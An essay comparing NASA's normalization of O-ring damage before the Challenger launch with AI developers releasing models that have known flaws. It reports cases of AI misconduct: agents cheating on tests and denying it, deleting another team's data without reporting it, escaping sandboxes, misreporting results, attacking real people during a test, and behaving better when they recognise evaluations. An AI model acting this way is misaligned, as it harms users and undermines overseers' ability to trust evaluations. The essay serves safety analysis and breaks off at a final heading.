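# Normalization of deviance in the iterative release of flawed AI models

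## What is normalization of deviance, and how did it lead to the Challenger launch?

Normalization of deviance is the process by which an organization comes to accept departures from its own safety standards because repeated departures have not ended in disaster. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) to explain why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986, with a defect in its booster rockets that engineers had known about for years. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven people aboard died. Safety specialists have since applied the idea to aviation and medicine. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because AI developers also release products with defects they know about.

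Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers practise iterative deployment: they release successive models to the public, learn from the failures and correct the next version. A known flaw is a defect that the developer has observed or documented before releasing the model. Three kinds come up repeatedly. Users can jailbreak a model by finding an input that gets it to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A model can hallucinate, presenting a false statement as fact. It can also engage in reward hacking, earning a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend, for instance by tampering with the test that checks its code. Developers describe such flaws in a system card, the report they publish with a model on its tests and risks. Many also have a safety framework, a written policy on which capabilities require which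 safeguards before they continue training or release a model. People disagree about whether these practices are sensible trial and error or a slow loosening of standards, and much of the case for the second view rests on the comparison with Challenger.

Vaughan uses "normalize" narrowly, to mean officially deciding that a result is acceptable even though it contradicts the group's own prediction. *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997) describes how this happened when shuttle boosters came back damaged. Managers and engineers first treated the damage as a sign of potential danger because the design had not performed as they had predicted. They then analysed the damage and officially reclassified it as acceptable. "Deviance" here refers to the hardware's departure from its predicted performance, and no employee had to break a rule or hide anything for it to be normalized.

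### The joint and its original standard

The shuttle launched on two solid rocket boosters. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built them in segments that crews stacked at the launch site, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work. The segments met at "field joints," where two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, had to keep burning gas inside the casing. A layer of putty was meant to shield the rings from the heat. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by William Rogers, traced the rings' history in its 1986 report. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings, much less burn them. That expectation was the baseline, the standard for judging whether a flaw is acceptable.

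In a test in September 1977, before any shuttle flew, engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of an ignited motor. Thiokol's analysis had predicted that the pressure would close the joint, but the joint opened by as much as 0.052 inches. This meant the rings would be squeezed less tightly just after ignition. Thiokol's engineers did not think this "joint rotation" would cause significant problems, but engineers at Marshall did. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote that October that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He also drafted two memos that his branch chief, John Miller, signed in January 1978 and January 1979. The first warned of hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure. The Commission could find no reply. In 1980 a NASA review committee asked for full-scale tests, including motor firings at temperatures from 40 to 90°F, and program staff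 answered that the tests already done or under way were enough.

That November NASA listed the joint as "Criticality 1R", its label for a part that has a backup but whose total failure could destroy the vehicle. In the same entry, NASA acknowledged that nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal if the primary one failed after the motor had reached about 40 percent of its maximum expected pressure.

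The first damage in flight occurred on the second shuttle mission, in November 1981, when hot gas eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches, roughly a fifth of its thickness. No recovered field joint ever showed deeper erosion of a primary ring, yet nobody mentioned the damage at the readiness review for the next flight. Vaughan regards this first acceptance as the critical one because the group had expected no damage, found some, and accepted it. A manager told her there was no going back after the first accepted imperfection.

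By the end of 1982, further tests had persuaded Marshall's managers that the secondary ring could not serve as a backup once the joint rotated, so they removed the "R" from the joint's label. The new label put the joint in conflict with a program rule that flight systems must be able to survive a failure and still end the mission safely. NASA therefore issued a waiver, a formal decision to proceed although a safety requirement is not met. A headquarters official signed it on March 28, 1983, a week before the next launch. Although the joint now officially had no dependable backup, people still talked as if it did. Glynn Lunney, a former shuttle program manager, told the Commission that he had handled the waiver assuming that both seals would work except with an unlucky combination of dimensions.

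### One flight through the five steps

Vaughan divides each round of these decisions into five steps: a signal of potential danger, an official act acknowledging the increased risk, a review of the evidence, an official act accepting the risk, and a launch. NASA's mission STS 41-B, launched on February 3, 1984, closely fits this sequence, and most of the steps can be dated from the Commission's documents.

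The signal came when workers took the recovered boosters apart. A primary ring in a field joint of the left booster had a charred stretch about an inch long and up to 0.05 inches deep, and a ring in a nozzle joint of the right booster had also eroded. Thiokol filed a problem report and Marshall opened a numbered record in its tracking system. Together, these were the official acknowledgment. Miller warned that both rings in a joint could burn if the putty failed. His colleague Keith Coates complained that Thiokol had not justified its confidence in a damaged ring and called its plan for resolving the problem very weak.

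The review relied on a calculation and a laboratory test. Thiokol calculated that a jet of hot gas could erode a ring by 0.090 inches at most, and the test indicated that a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion would still seal at 3,000 pounds per square inch. Marshall relied on this margin of 0.005 inches when it recorded, in an entry of March 8, that the erosion was no constraint on future launches. On March 30 the top review board, at NASA headquarters, approved the next mission, 41-C, while accepting that some erosion might occur. Mission 41-C flew on April 6 and came back with an eroded nozzle ring and signs of heat on a ring in a field joint.

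The next round of decisions therefore started from a different baseline. In 1977 engineers had asked whether the joint would behave as designed, but after 41-B they asked whether the damage would stay under 0.090 inches. When worse damage turned up in early 1985, the chart for the headquarters board listed the risk as acceptable and cited the 41-C review as its authority. Human Factors 101's *Normalisation of deviance* (2016) describes the general mechanism, in which each "new normal" becomes a baseline that allows further deviance. Vaughan stresses that each of these decisions looked correct and unremarkable on its own. The participants saw where the decisions were heading only in hindsight.

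The review did produce an order to look for a fix. In April 1984 headquarters asked for a formal review of how crews sealed the joints, and Thiokol sent a plan in May. The shuttle kept flying until the final response came 15 months later, in August 1985, and afterwards. Meanwhile, the engineers were making the erosion more frequent by changing a pre-launch test. Crews blew air into the joint to check that the rings were in place, and from 41-B onward they used a higher pressure in the field joints. The air made holes in the putty that let jets of hot gas through. The first nine flights, before the change, had produced one field-joint anomaly, but more than half of the flights after it had one. Thiokol and NASA understood the connection but kept the higher pressure because they wanted to be sure that each ring could seal.

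### Cold, and a constraint that did not constrain

On January 24, 1985, shuttle flight 51-C took off with its joints at 53°F, the coldest launch to that date. Both boosters came back with erosion, and for the first time heat had reached a secondary ring. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who inspected the parts, found coal-black grease between the rings because gas had got past the primary ring before it sealed. In February Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature made this more likely and that it might happen again on the next flight. Thiokol concluded that the condition is "not desirable but is acceptable." The briefing at Marshall ran to 18 pages, but headquarters was shown only a single chart, which didn't mention temperature.

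Thiokol then measured how fast a compressed ring springs back when the metal around it moves away. A booster joint must seal within a fraction of a second. At 100°F the ring kept contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

In June 1985, engineers found a worse problem in a different joint, a nozzle joint from flight 51-B. Its primary ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded 0.171 inches of the ring, nearly twice the maximum in Thiokol's model, and had begun to erode the secondary ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded by imposing a "launch constraint". Under Marshall's definition, this held up launches until engineers had resolved the problem or could give sufficient reason to believe that it would not occur on the next flight.

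Mulloy then waived the constraint for every flight that followed, six in a row before Challenger's last mission. He told the Commission that the constraint required him to address the problem at each readiness review and to check that new observations fell within past experience. He also argued that the failed ring had passed its leak check at a low pressure, at which putty could mask a bad seal, and that later nozzles would be checked at the higher pressure. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked him why the erosion model should be trusted for the field joint if it had failed for the nozzle joint. Mulloy replied that the leak check on the field joints already ran at the higher pressure. This answered the concern about undetected bad rings, but it gave no reason to trust the model's maximum for erosion, which the hardware had just exceeded.

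The engineers were growing more concerned. On July 31 Boisjoly wrote to Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, that the company had wrongly accepted that it could fly without fear of failure while it ran tests. If a field joint failed in the same way, he thought, the chances of success would be about even, and failure would kill people. Yet on August 19 Thiokol and Marshall managers briefed NASA headquarters on the whole history of erosion and concluded that it was safe to continue flying, subject to conditions such as the high-pressure leak check. A Thiokol task force on the seals struggled to get resources. In December the company asked Marshall to close the problem in its tracking system, although the task force had not solved it. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who wrote up the case for closure, told the Commission he did so "because I was asked to do it." An entry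 of January 23, 1986, five days before Challenger flew, marked the problem closed. Mulloy later called this an error.

### The teleconference of January 27, 1986

On the afternoon before the launch, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F at the scheduled time. Thiokol's engineers objected to launching, and that evening 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the issue by telephone. According to testimony to the Commission, Boisjoly argued that cold would stiffen the rings and slow the seal, so the joint might need its secondary ring at a point when that ring was no longer reliable. Lund presented the recommendation not to launch with the rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature in the engineers' experience.

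Marshall's managers challenged the reasoning, asking how temperature could be the cause when one flight had shown soot behind the primary ring at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had left far more soot, but he could not quantify his concern when asked. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled at the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy protested that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might keep the shuttle from flying until April.

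Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through their sketches and photographs again and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision among themselves and told NASA that the company now recommended launching. Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to prove that it was ready to fly, but that evening it was trying to prove that the motor would not work, which it could not do.

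The data for a stronger argument existed. The participants had compared only the flights with damaged rings, and among those the damage had no clear relation to temperature. The Commission added the undamaged flights to the plot. Three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above had damage, compared with all four flights at 63°F or below. These counts match the field joints in the Commission's table, though nozzle rings also eroded on many warm flights. The air temperature at Challenger's launch was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The Commission put the joint at 31°F, more than twenty degrees below the coldest previous flight.

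### Three causes

In *System Effects*, a chapter that extends her analysis to the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, Vaughan names three causes that together led competent people to carry on for so long.

One is the culture that the work group produced for itself, by which she means the belief, shared by the managers and engineers responsible for the boosters, that the joint was safe. They formed this belief from evidence that was hard to interpret as it arrived, and every safe return strengthened it. Some signals were mixed. A damaged flight would be followed by several clean ones, and the group would conclude that it had fixed the problem. Some signals were weak, as when the cold before flight 51-C was so unusual that nobody expected it to recur. Others became routine. When erosion turned up on flight after flight in 1985, engineers took its regularity as proof that they understood the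 joint. Damage also didn't seem alarming in itself, because the shuttle was a new kind of machine that came back from every mission with something wrong, and NASA had a procedure, set down in 1981, for deciding which remaining risks were acceptable.

Vaughan probably understates how strong the cold signal was. She quotes Boisjoly as saying that there was no scramble for temperature data after 51-C. But the Commission established that Thiokol ran its springback tests in 1985 in response to that flight, and Boisjoly testified that he and Thompson had been trying to get more such data since October. A few people in the work group had begun to doubt the shared belief months before the launch, but they had no result that their colleagues would accept as enough to overturn it.

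That failure belongs to her next cause, the culture of production. In the Apollo years, Congress had paid for almost anything NASA wanted. To win approval for the shuttle, the agency had presented it as a kind of bus service that would largely pay for itself, and after only four flights top officials declared it operational. Schedule pressure and paperwork became part of everyone's working day. The old engineering culture, which demanded rigorous numbers behind every recommendation, survived alongside them. Vaughan argues that the combination was worse than any one of them. As long as the group had figures in favour of flying, it could not interrupt the schedule to find out why the joint behaved as it did, and an engineer's hunch did not count against figures. People who had followed every procedure also felt they had done everything possible for safety. Such a culture could be expected to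 put an engineer in Boisjoly's position during the teleconference, with a well-founded worry and no way to quantify it.

The remaining cause is structural secrecy, Vaughan's term for the way an organization's structure can hide the seriousness of a problem from the people who oversee it, even when no one intends to conceal it. NASA's readiness reviews rose through four levels, from the contractor to headquarters, and each level depended on analysis from the one below. The shrinking briefing on flight 51-C is an example. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, described another to the Commission. The booster project did not class erosion as an anomaly, so it filed no anomaly reports on it, and none reached his office. The safety staff did not correct this, since they depended on the program for money and authority. Nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the January 27 teleconference,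 as the Commission noted in a chapter titled "The Silent Safety Program".

Structure does not explain everything, however. In August 1985, headquarters received a history of the erosion that the Commission judged detailed enough to require a correction before the next flight. Officials there also received the project's assurance that it was safe to fly, and they accepted it.

### Mistake or gamble?

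A simpler explanation is that the managers knew the launch was dangerous and took the chance. Researchers who study corporate crime call this the amoral calculator model. In *Rational choice situated action and the social control of organizations*, Vaughan writes that the model traces misconduct to individual decision makers, who weigh what they could lose from a violation against what they could gain. She told Columbia Magazine that the case had at first looked to her like typical misconduct by "amoral, calculating managers".

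The evidence for it is considerable. Thiokol's engineers had opposed the launch the night before, and Boisjoly testified that he heard no engineer speak in favour of launching before or after the private caucus. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed itself at Marshall's urging, and contrary to the views of its engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer." It criticized Marshall for tending to contain serious problems instead of reporting them upward, and judged that launch constraints had been waived at the expense of safety. Neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, the headquarters official at the top of the launch decision chain, had heard about the engineers' objections. Two shuttle officials said in interviews that NASA had approved the 1983 waiver so that the next mission could fly, but the man who signed it denied this. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the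 Marshall center, summarizes the Commission as finding that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

Vaughan disputes the charge that NASA managers knowingly gambled on the launch, which is different from the charge that they should have known the danger. She used a much larger body of records than most critics had. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recalls that she had more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents at the National Archives, as well as transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, many of them with people who never testified in public. To test the hypothesis of misconduct, she picked the three most controversial alleged rule violations. In the thirteenth month of the project, she discovered that the actions had complied with NASA's rules, and she rejected the hypothesis.

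Vaughan's firefighting article lists other findings about both the engineers and the managers. The Thiokol engineers who protested on January 27 had themselves recommended accepting the risk for years. Some engineers favoured the launch, though investigators did not call them to testify, and all but two agreed that the case against it was flawed and unlikely to convince anyone. The engineers who prepared the charts had worked in a rush, some without seeing one another's work, and had included data suggesting that the rings would hold at 30°F. During Thiokol's caucus, people at the other two sites expected a cancellation, and the top decision maker at Marshall was listing the people he would need to call to stop the launch. A manager who believed the morning launch was unsafe could easily have moved it to a second launch window that afternoon, when forecasters expected temperatures between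 40 and 50°F.

This last argument is hard to answer. The afternoon would still have been colder than Thiokol's limit of 53°F, but someone consciously gambling with seven lives would surely have waited a few hours for warmer weather when the delay would have caused so little trouble. Her claim that Marshall's managers obeyed every launch decision rule is less convincing. The Commission cited a NASA requirement that project managers report launch constraints to the program office at the next level up, and Mulloy's constraint never reached that office. Both may be right, since the requirement belonged to the system for reporting problems and not to the launch rules proper. Even so, Marshall broke a rule about reporting safety information.

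On the whole, the record supports Vaughan's account of what the managers believed, though they may still have believed it too easily. An important customer's displeasure can change how an honest person reads ambiguous data, and Lund's testimony about the reversed burden of proof sounds like an example of this. Even the Commission's most quoted line fits Vaughan's theory better than the view that the managers were amoral calculators. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette, but he went on to describe the reasoning of people who think the risk has fallen because they got away with it last time.

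The dispute matters for AI because the two explanations call for different evidence. If danger came only from cynics, one would look for concealment and broken rules. On Vaughan's account, sincere people can follow their procedures, document each flaw and still come to accept risks they would never have agreed to at the start. So neither a developer's good faith nor a thorough system card is enough to show whether its standards have slipped. One has to compare what the developer accepts now with what it once said it would accept.

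### Neighbouring theories

Two other theories of disaster resemble this one. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little slack, small failures will sometimes combine into a catastrophe that nobody could have foreseen. Such accidents require no loosening of standards. Challenger is a poor example of one because there had been years of warnings about the part that failed. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described how people at work adapt to cost and workload pressures until their everyday practice is close to the limit of what is safe. The course text *Rasmussen and practical drift* starts from the point that written procedures are always incomplete, so front-line staff must sometimes depart from them. Sidney Dekker's "drift into failure" extends the idea to whole organizations that slide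 toward disaster through small, locally sensible steps. Vaughan's concept is the most specific. It requires a standard that the group itself held, a departure that the group noticed, and an official decision to accept that departure, all of which leave traces in documents. In the chapters that follow, "drift" means the outcome of that process, a gradual increase in accepted risk that no one decided on as a whole.

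## Which flaws do AI developers know about when they release a model?

Before a release, developers test their models for jailbreaks, hallucination, reward hacking and actions that overstep instructions, and they publish much of what they find. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has separate sections on the model's biological, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities and on the safeguards around them. Outside groups also test the models, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organization, and Gray Swan, a security company that runs public contests to break models.

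The flaws have changed in different ways from one generation to the next. Jailbreaks have become harder to find in some systems but have not disappeared. Hallucination rates in OpenAI's models rose and then fell during 2025. Cheating rates dropped steeply in several of the newest 2026 models, but models have also become better at recognizing tests, so the drop is hard to interpret.

### Jailbreaks

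UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarizes two years of tests on leading models. UK AISI found a "universal" jailbreak, a technique that overrides the safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. For requests related to biological misuse, however, an expert needed about 40 times as long to find one in one model as in another released six months earlier. The technology outlet Hyperight described this as a change from minutes of work to hours.

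That comparison covers two models and one category of request, and UK AISI reported rising effort only for certain models and categories. It shows what a developer can achieve in an area it defends heavily, but not that models in general became 40 times safer.

Gray Swan has more recent figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026. Its researchers use jailbreaks to seek help with chemical or biological weapons and report the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chance was 1.4% for chemical requests and 2.9% for biological ones with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

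An attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had the same independent probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 1.4% per attempt, this chance passes one half after 50 attempts, and at 5.7% after 12. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and some requests may fail with every technique. Still, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan found these safeguards weakening under sustained pressure, so a low success rate for single attempts overstates the protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

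Public contests provide more data but show no clear trend. Gray Swan (2025) reports that participants in a month-long contest in spring 2025 succeeded in 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, or 3.4%. Gray Swan's 2026 tracker lists 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%. The models and challenges differed, so the small fall may mean nothing. Success rates vary much more among current models. In a November 2026 contest, attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Some developers evidently release models with much weaker protection than others have already achieved.

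### Hallucination

The best-known explanation of hallucination came from OpenAI. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued that these errors arise from ordinary statistics and persist because of how the industry grades models. To illustrate the problem, they asked a leading model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

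The errors begin in pre-training, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues compared writing with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that wrote only valid statements could also be used as a judge, by checking the probability it assigns to each statement. Writing without errors must therefore be at least as hard as judging without errors. Mathematically, a model's rate of generated errors is at least about twice its error rate as a judge, minus some correction terms.

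A model can judge some kinds of facts better than others. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't, so a model has little to learn from when someone's birthday appears only once in the training text. According to the paper, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pre-trained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

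Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so it should always guess. Kalai and colleagues found that nearly all of the ten influential benchmarks they examined worked this way. They proposed telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model that is only 60% sure does better by abstaining.

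OpenAI compared two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. A ranking by correct answers would put o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

Hallucination has also grown worse between generations. In the April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported hallucination rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini on a set of questions about public figures, compared with 16% for the older o1. That August, it reported that the reasoning version of GPT-5 gave 78% fewer responses with a major factual error than o3 on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations. All these models are now old, and the rates depend heavily on the test, since short questions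 about obscure facts are deliberately hard. But the sequence is useful for judging iterative deployment, because OpenAI released models after measuring that they hallucinated more than an older one, then reported a large reduction four months later.

If this explanation is right, hallucination is partly a developer's choice. Kalai and colleagues hold that a model can avoid false statements by abstaining when it is unsure. But a model that declined half of its users' questions would be less appealing, so developers have to decide how many errors to accept in exchange for more answers.

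### Cheating and overstepping instructions

Many models now work as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps with little supervision, which gives them more opportunities for reward hacking and unauthorized actions. To test for reward hacking, Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times, as Faisal describes. It counted tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

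Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%. Newer models from the same developer generally did better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5%, far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Flash is Google's lighter, cheaper line, so the comparison is not purely between generations. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences among the best-performing models could be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers.

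Anthropic's own tests indicate an even larger improvement. The company placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems, and recorded whether they used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that this happened in 39% of scenarios with Mythos 5, released in June 2026, and 3.1% with Mythos 5.2, released in November.

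An earlier study by UK AISI shows how common the problem was in mid-2026. Its researchers reviewed cybersecurity tests in which no one had prompted the models to cheat, and counted an action as cheating if it went outside the scope of the task or broke an explicit rule. An automated monitor labelled the violations in each run, and because it could miss some, the results are lower bounds. Every model tried to cheat in some runs, as Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported in July. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When researchers questioned the models afterwards, the models often didn't admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

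All of these percentages depend on the test conditions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% did so when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". A low cheating rate for a single agent may therefore be a poor guide to how a team of agents will behave, and developers increasingly sell models for use in teams.

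Evidence from outside formal tests is plentiful but rough. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by the project Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports from users who said their agents misbehaved. An AI classifier rated 3.4% of them severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and about 41% negligible. Nobody has verified the reports, and nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how many tasks agents completed without trouble. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, keeps a smaller collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, drawn partly from its own tests. It includes 25 cases that involve both overreach and deception. No agent in those cases effectively disabled its monitors or erased the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 25 if someone had applied it.

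A falling rate of cheating also doesn't guarantee less harm. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, UK AISI warned that consequences could grow with capability even if the rate stayed constant, because stronger models could find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a September 2026 review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, cites several sources that found that exploits had come to require more steps and more complex ones.

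### When a model recognizes the test

OpenAI acknowledges that its newer models can often detect when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model with this ability, which researchers call evaluation awareness, may behave better in a test than in ordinary use.

Suppose a model recognizes a share *s* of its test runs as tests, and cheats at rate *a* in those runs and rate *b* in the rest. Its measured cheating rate is *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*. Users should experience a rate close to *b*, provided the model does not mistake their work for a test. A new model can therefore get a better result because *b* has fallen, which benefits users, or just because it recognizes more tests and behaves well in them, which leaves users no better off.

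An informal experiment by a writer on the forum LessWrong suggests that both happened at Anthropic. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task designed to elicit cheating. Fable 5.2, the generally available version of Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards on the same underlying model, cheated in 34% of runs. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57%. In a second test, peralice added one line at the start of the prompt to tell the models that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, at 53%, but Fable 5.2's dropped to 7%. The newer model therefore cheated about 40% less often than the older one without the line and 87% less often with it. The experiment took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it shows how far a measured improvement can depend on whether the model is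 told it is in a test.

The same post gives another reason for caution. In a benchmark that peralice's group was developing, Fable 5.2 hardly cheated on most tasks. Its cheating rate averaged about 10%, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, although Gray Swan had measured both models at 4.1%. Fable 5.2 did cheat on a more ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. In some runs it also misreported the numbers used in its own code, which at first made the cheating look like a grader's error.

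The fall from 39% to 3.1% in Anthropic's sandbox test probably reflects a real improvement, but a smaller one than the two percentages suggest, because Mythos 5.2 may have behaved differently when it recognized a test. For evaluation awareness to explain the entire fall, the model would have had to recognize about 92% of the runs as tests, never reach outside in those runs, and still reach outside in 39% of the others. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) makes that conceivable, since it reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. However, a model can consider that possibility without acting on it. When Anthropic examined the model's internal states during its behavioural audit, it judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts.

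The 43% figure continues a rise from 32% for Opus 5 to 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) credits Anthropic with measuring evaluation awareness but objects that it gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This gap is serious because readers need that estimate to correct the other results in the system card.

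Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse, so the direction of its effect is uncertain. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that nothing is real. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to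 Push Malicious Code* (2026).

When a model recognizes a test, its score can misrepresent its ability as well. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognized a web-search test and decrypted the answers to it.

Developers have partial remedies for models behaving differently when tested. OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, when they are less likely to be performing for a test, and uses auditing agents to search for misbehaviour. In one audit, Anthropic chose its main case studies from transcripts in which the model had not mentioned being in an evaluation. It conceded that this was far from sufficient, and its system cards record that a model can be aware of an evaluation without mentioning it in writing.

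### How system cards word the acceptance of a flaw

Anthropic's documents from June to November 2026 show how one developer describes flaws that remain at release. In the June card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes still engages in "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals", and that analysis of its internal workings indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. In the same passage, Anthropic rated the model's behaviour as slightly worse than Mythos Preview's, about the same as Opus 4.8's, and better than that of all earlier Claude models and other developers' models. These comparisons rank Mythos 5 against other models but don't establish how much reckless behaviour would be too much.

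In August, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers Mythos 5 and presents a formal argument that the company's models are safe. In it, Anthropic claims that "Expected harm from known misalignment is low", but lists as a limitation that "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". Anthropic thus accepted the known flaws because it estimated that their expected harm was low, while warning that evaluations, one of the tools behind such estimates, might be weaker than it thought.

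The September card for Mythos 5.1 reported that an outside partner had seen the model exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files beyond its environment. Anthropic wrote, "we rate the incident as low severity and report it for transparency". It said other lapses occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored and were attempts to complete the user's task, without any independent goal. It also disclosed that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more often complied with instructions to assert things it knew to be false. In November, according to Help Net Security, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low, but acknowledged that the model more often suspected it was being tested, which made its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

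Anthropic was quite candid, publishing results that made a new model look worse than an old one and disclosing a partner's discovery as well as its own. But each admission comes with a reason for proceeding, such as a low frequency, a harmless motive or a favourable comparison. Thiokol's "not desirable but is acceptable" had the same form, as does almost any engineering approval of an imperfect product, so the wording alone cannot show that standards have slipped. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had decided what counted as "low severity" only after its partner found the model reading files outside the sandbox.

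## What standard would a flawed release deviate from?

NASA's booster engineers had put on record a prediction that hot gas would never reach the O-rings, and the first scorched ring contradicted it. Developers made no comparable prediction when they released language models. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, its announcement warned that the chatbot sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers. OpenAI's later statistical account of hallucination implies that a model that has only been pre-trained must make some errors. No developer's specification ever ruled out jailbreaks either.

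The main conceptual objection to applying Vaughan's theory to AI is that deviance requires a norm. If nobody ever required language models to be free of errors and jailbreaks, a developer that releases a model with both has not deviated from any standard. Critics could still call the release reckless, but they could not say that the developer's standards had slipped.

The objection refutes the loosest version of the Challenger comparison, which treats every known flaw as another eroded O-ring. A narrower standard may still apply. The candidates are the developer's safety framework, the law, the developer's published rules for model behaviour, the previous model's record and the standards of older engineering fields.

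### Safety frameworks and the laws that enforce them

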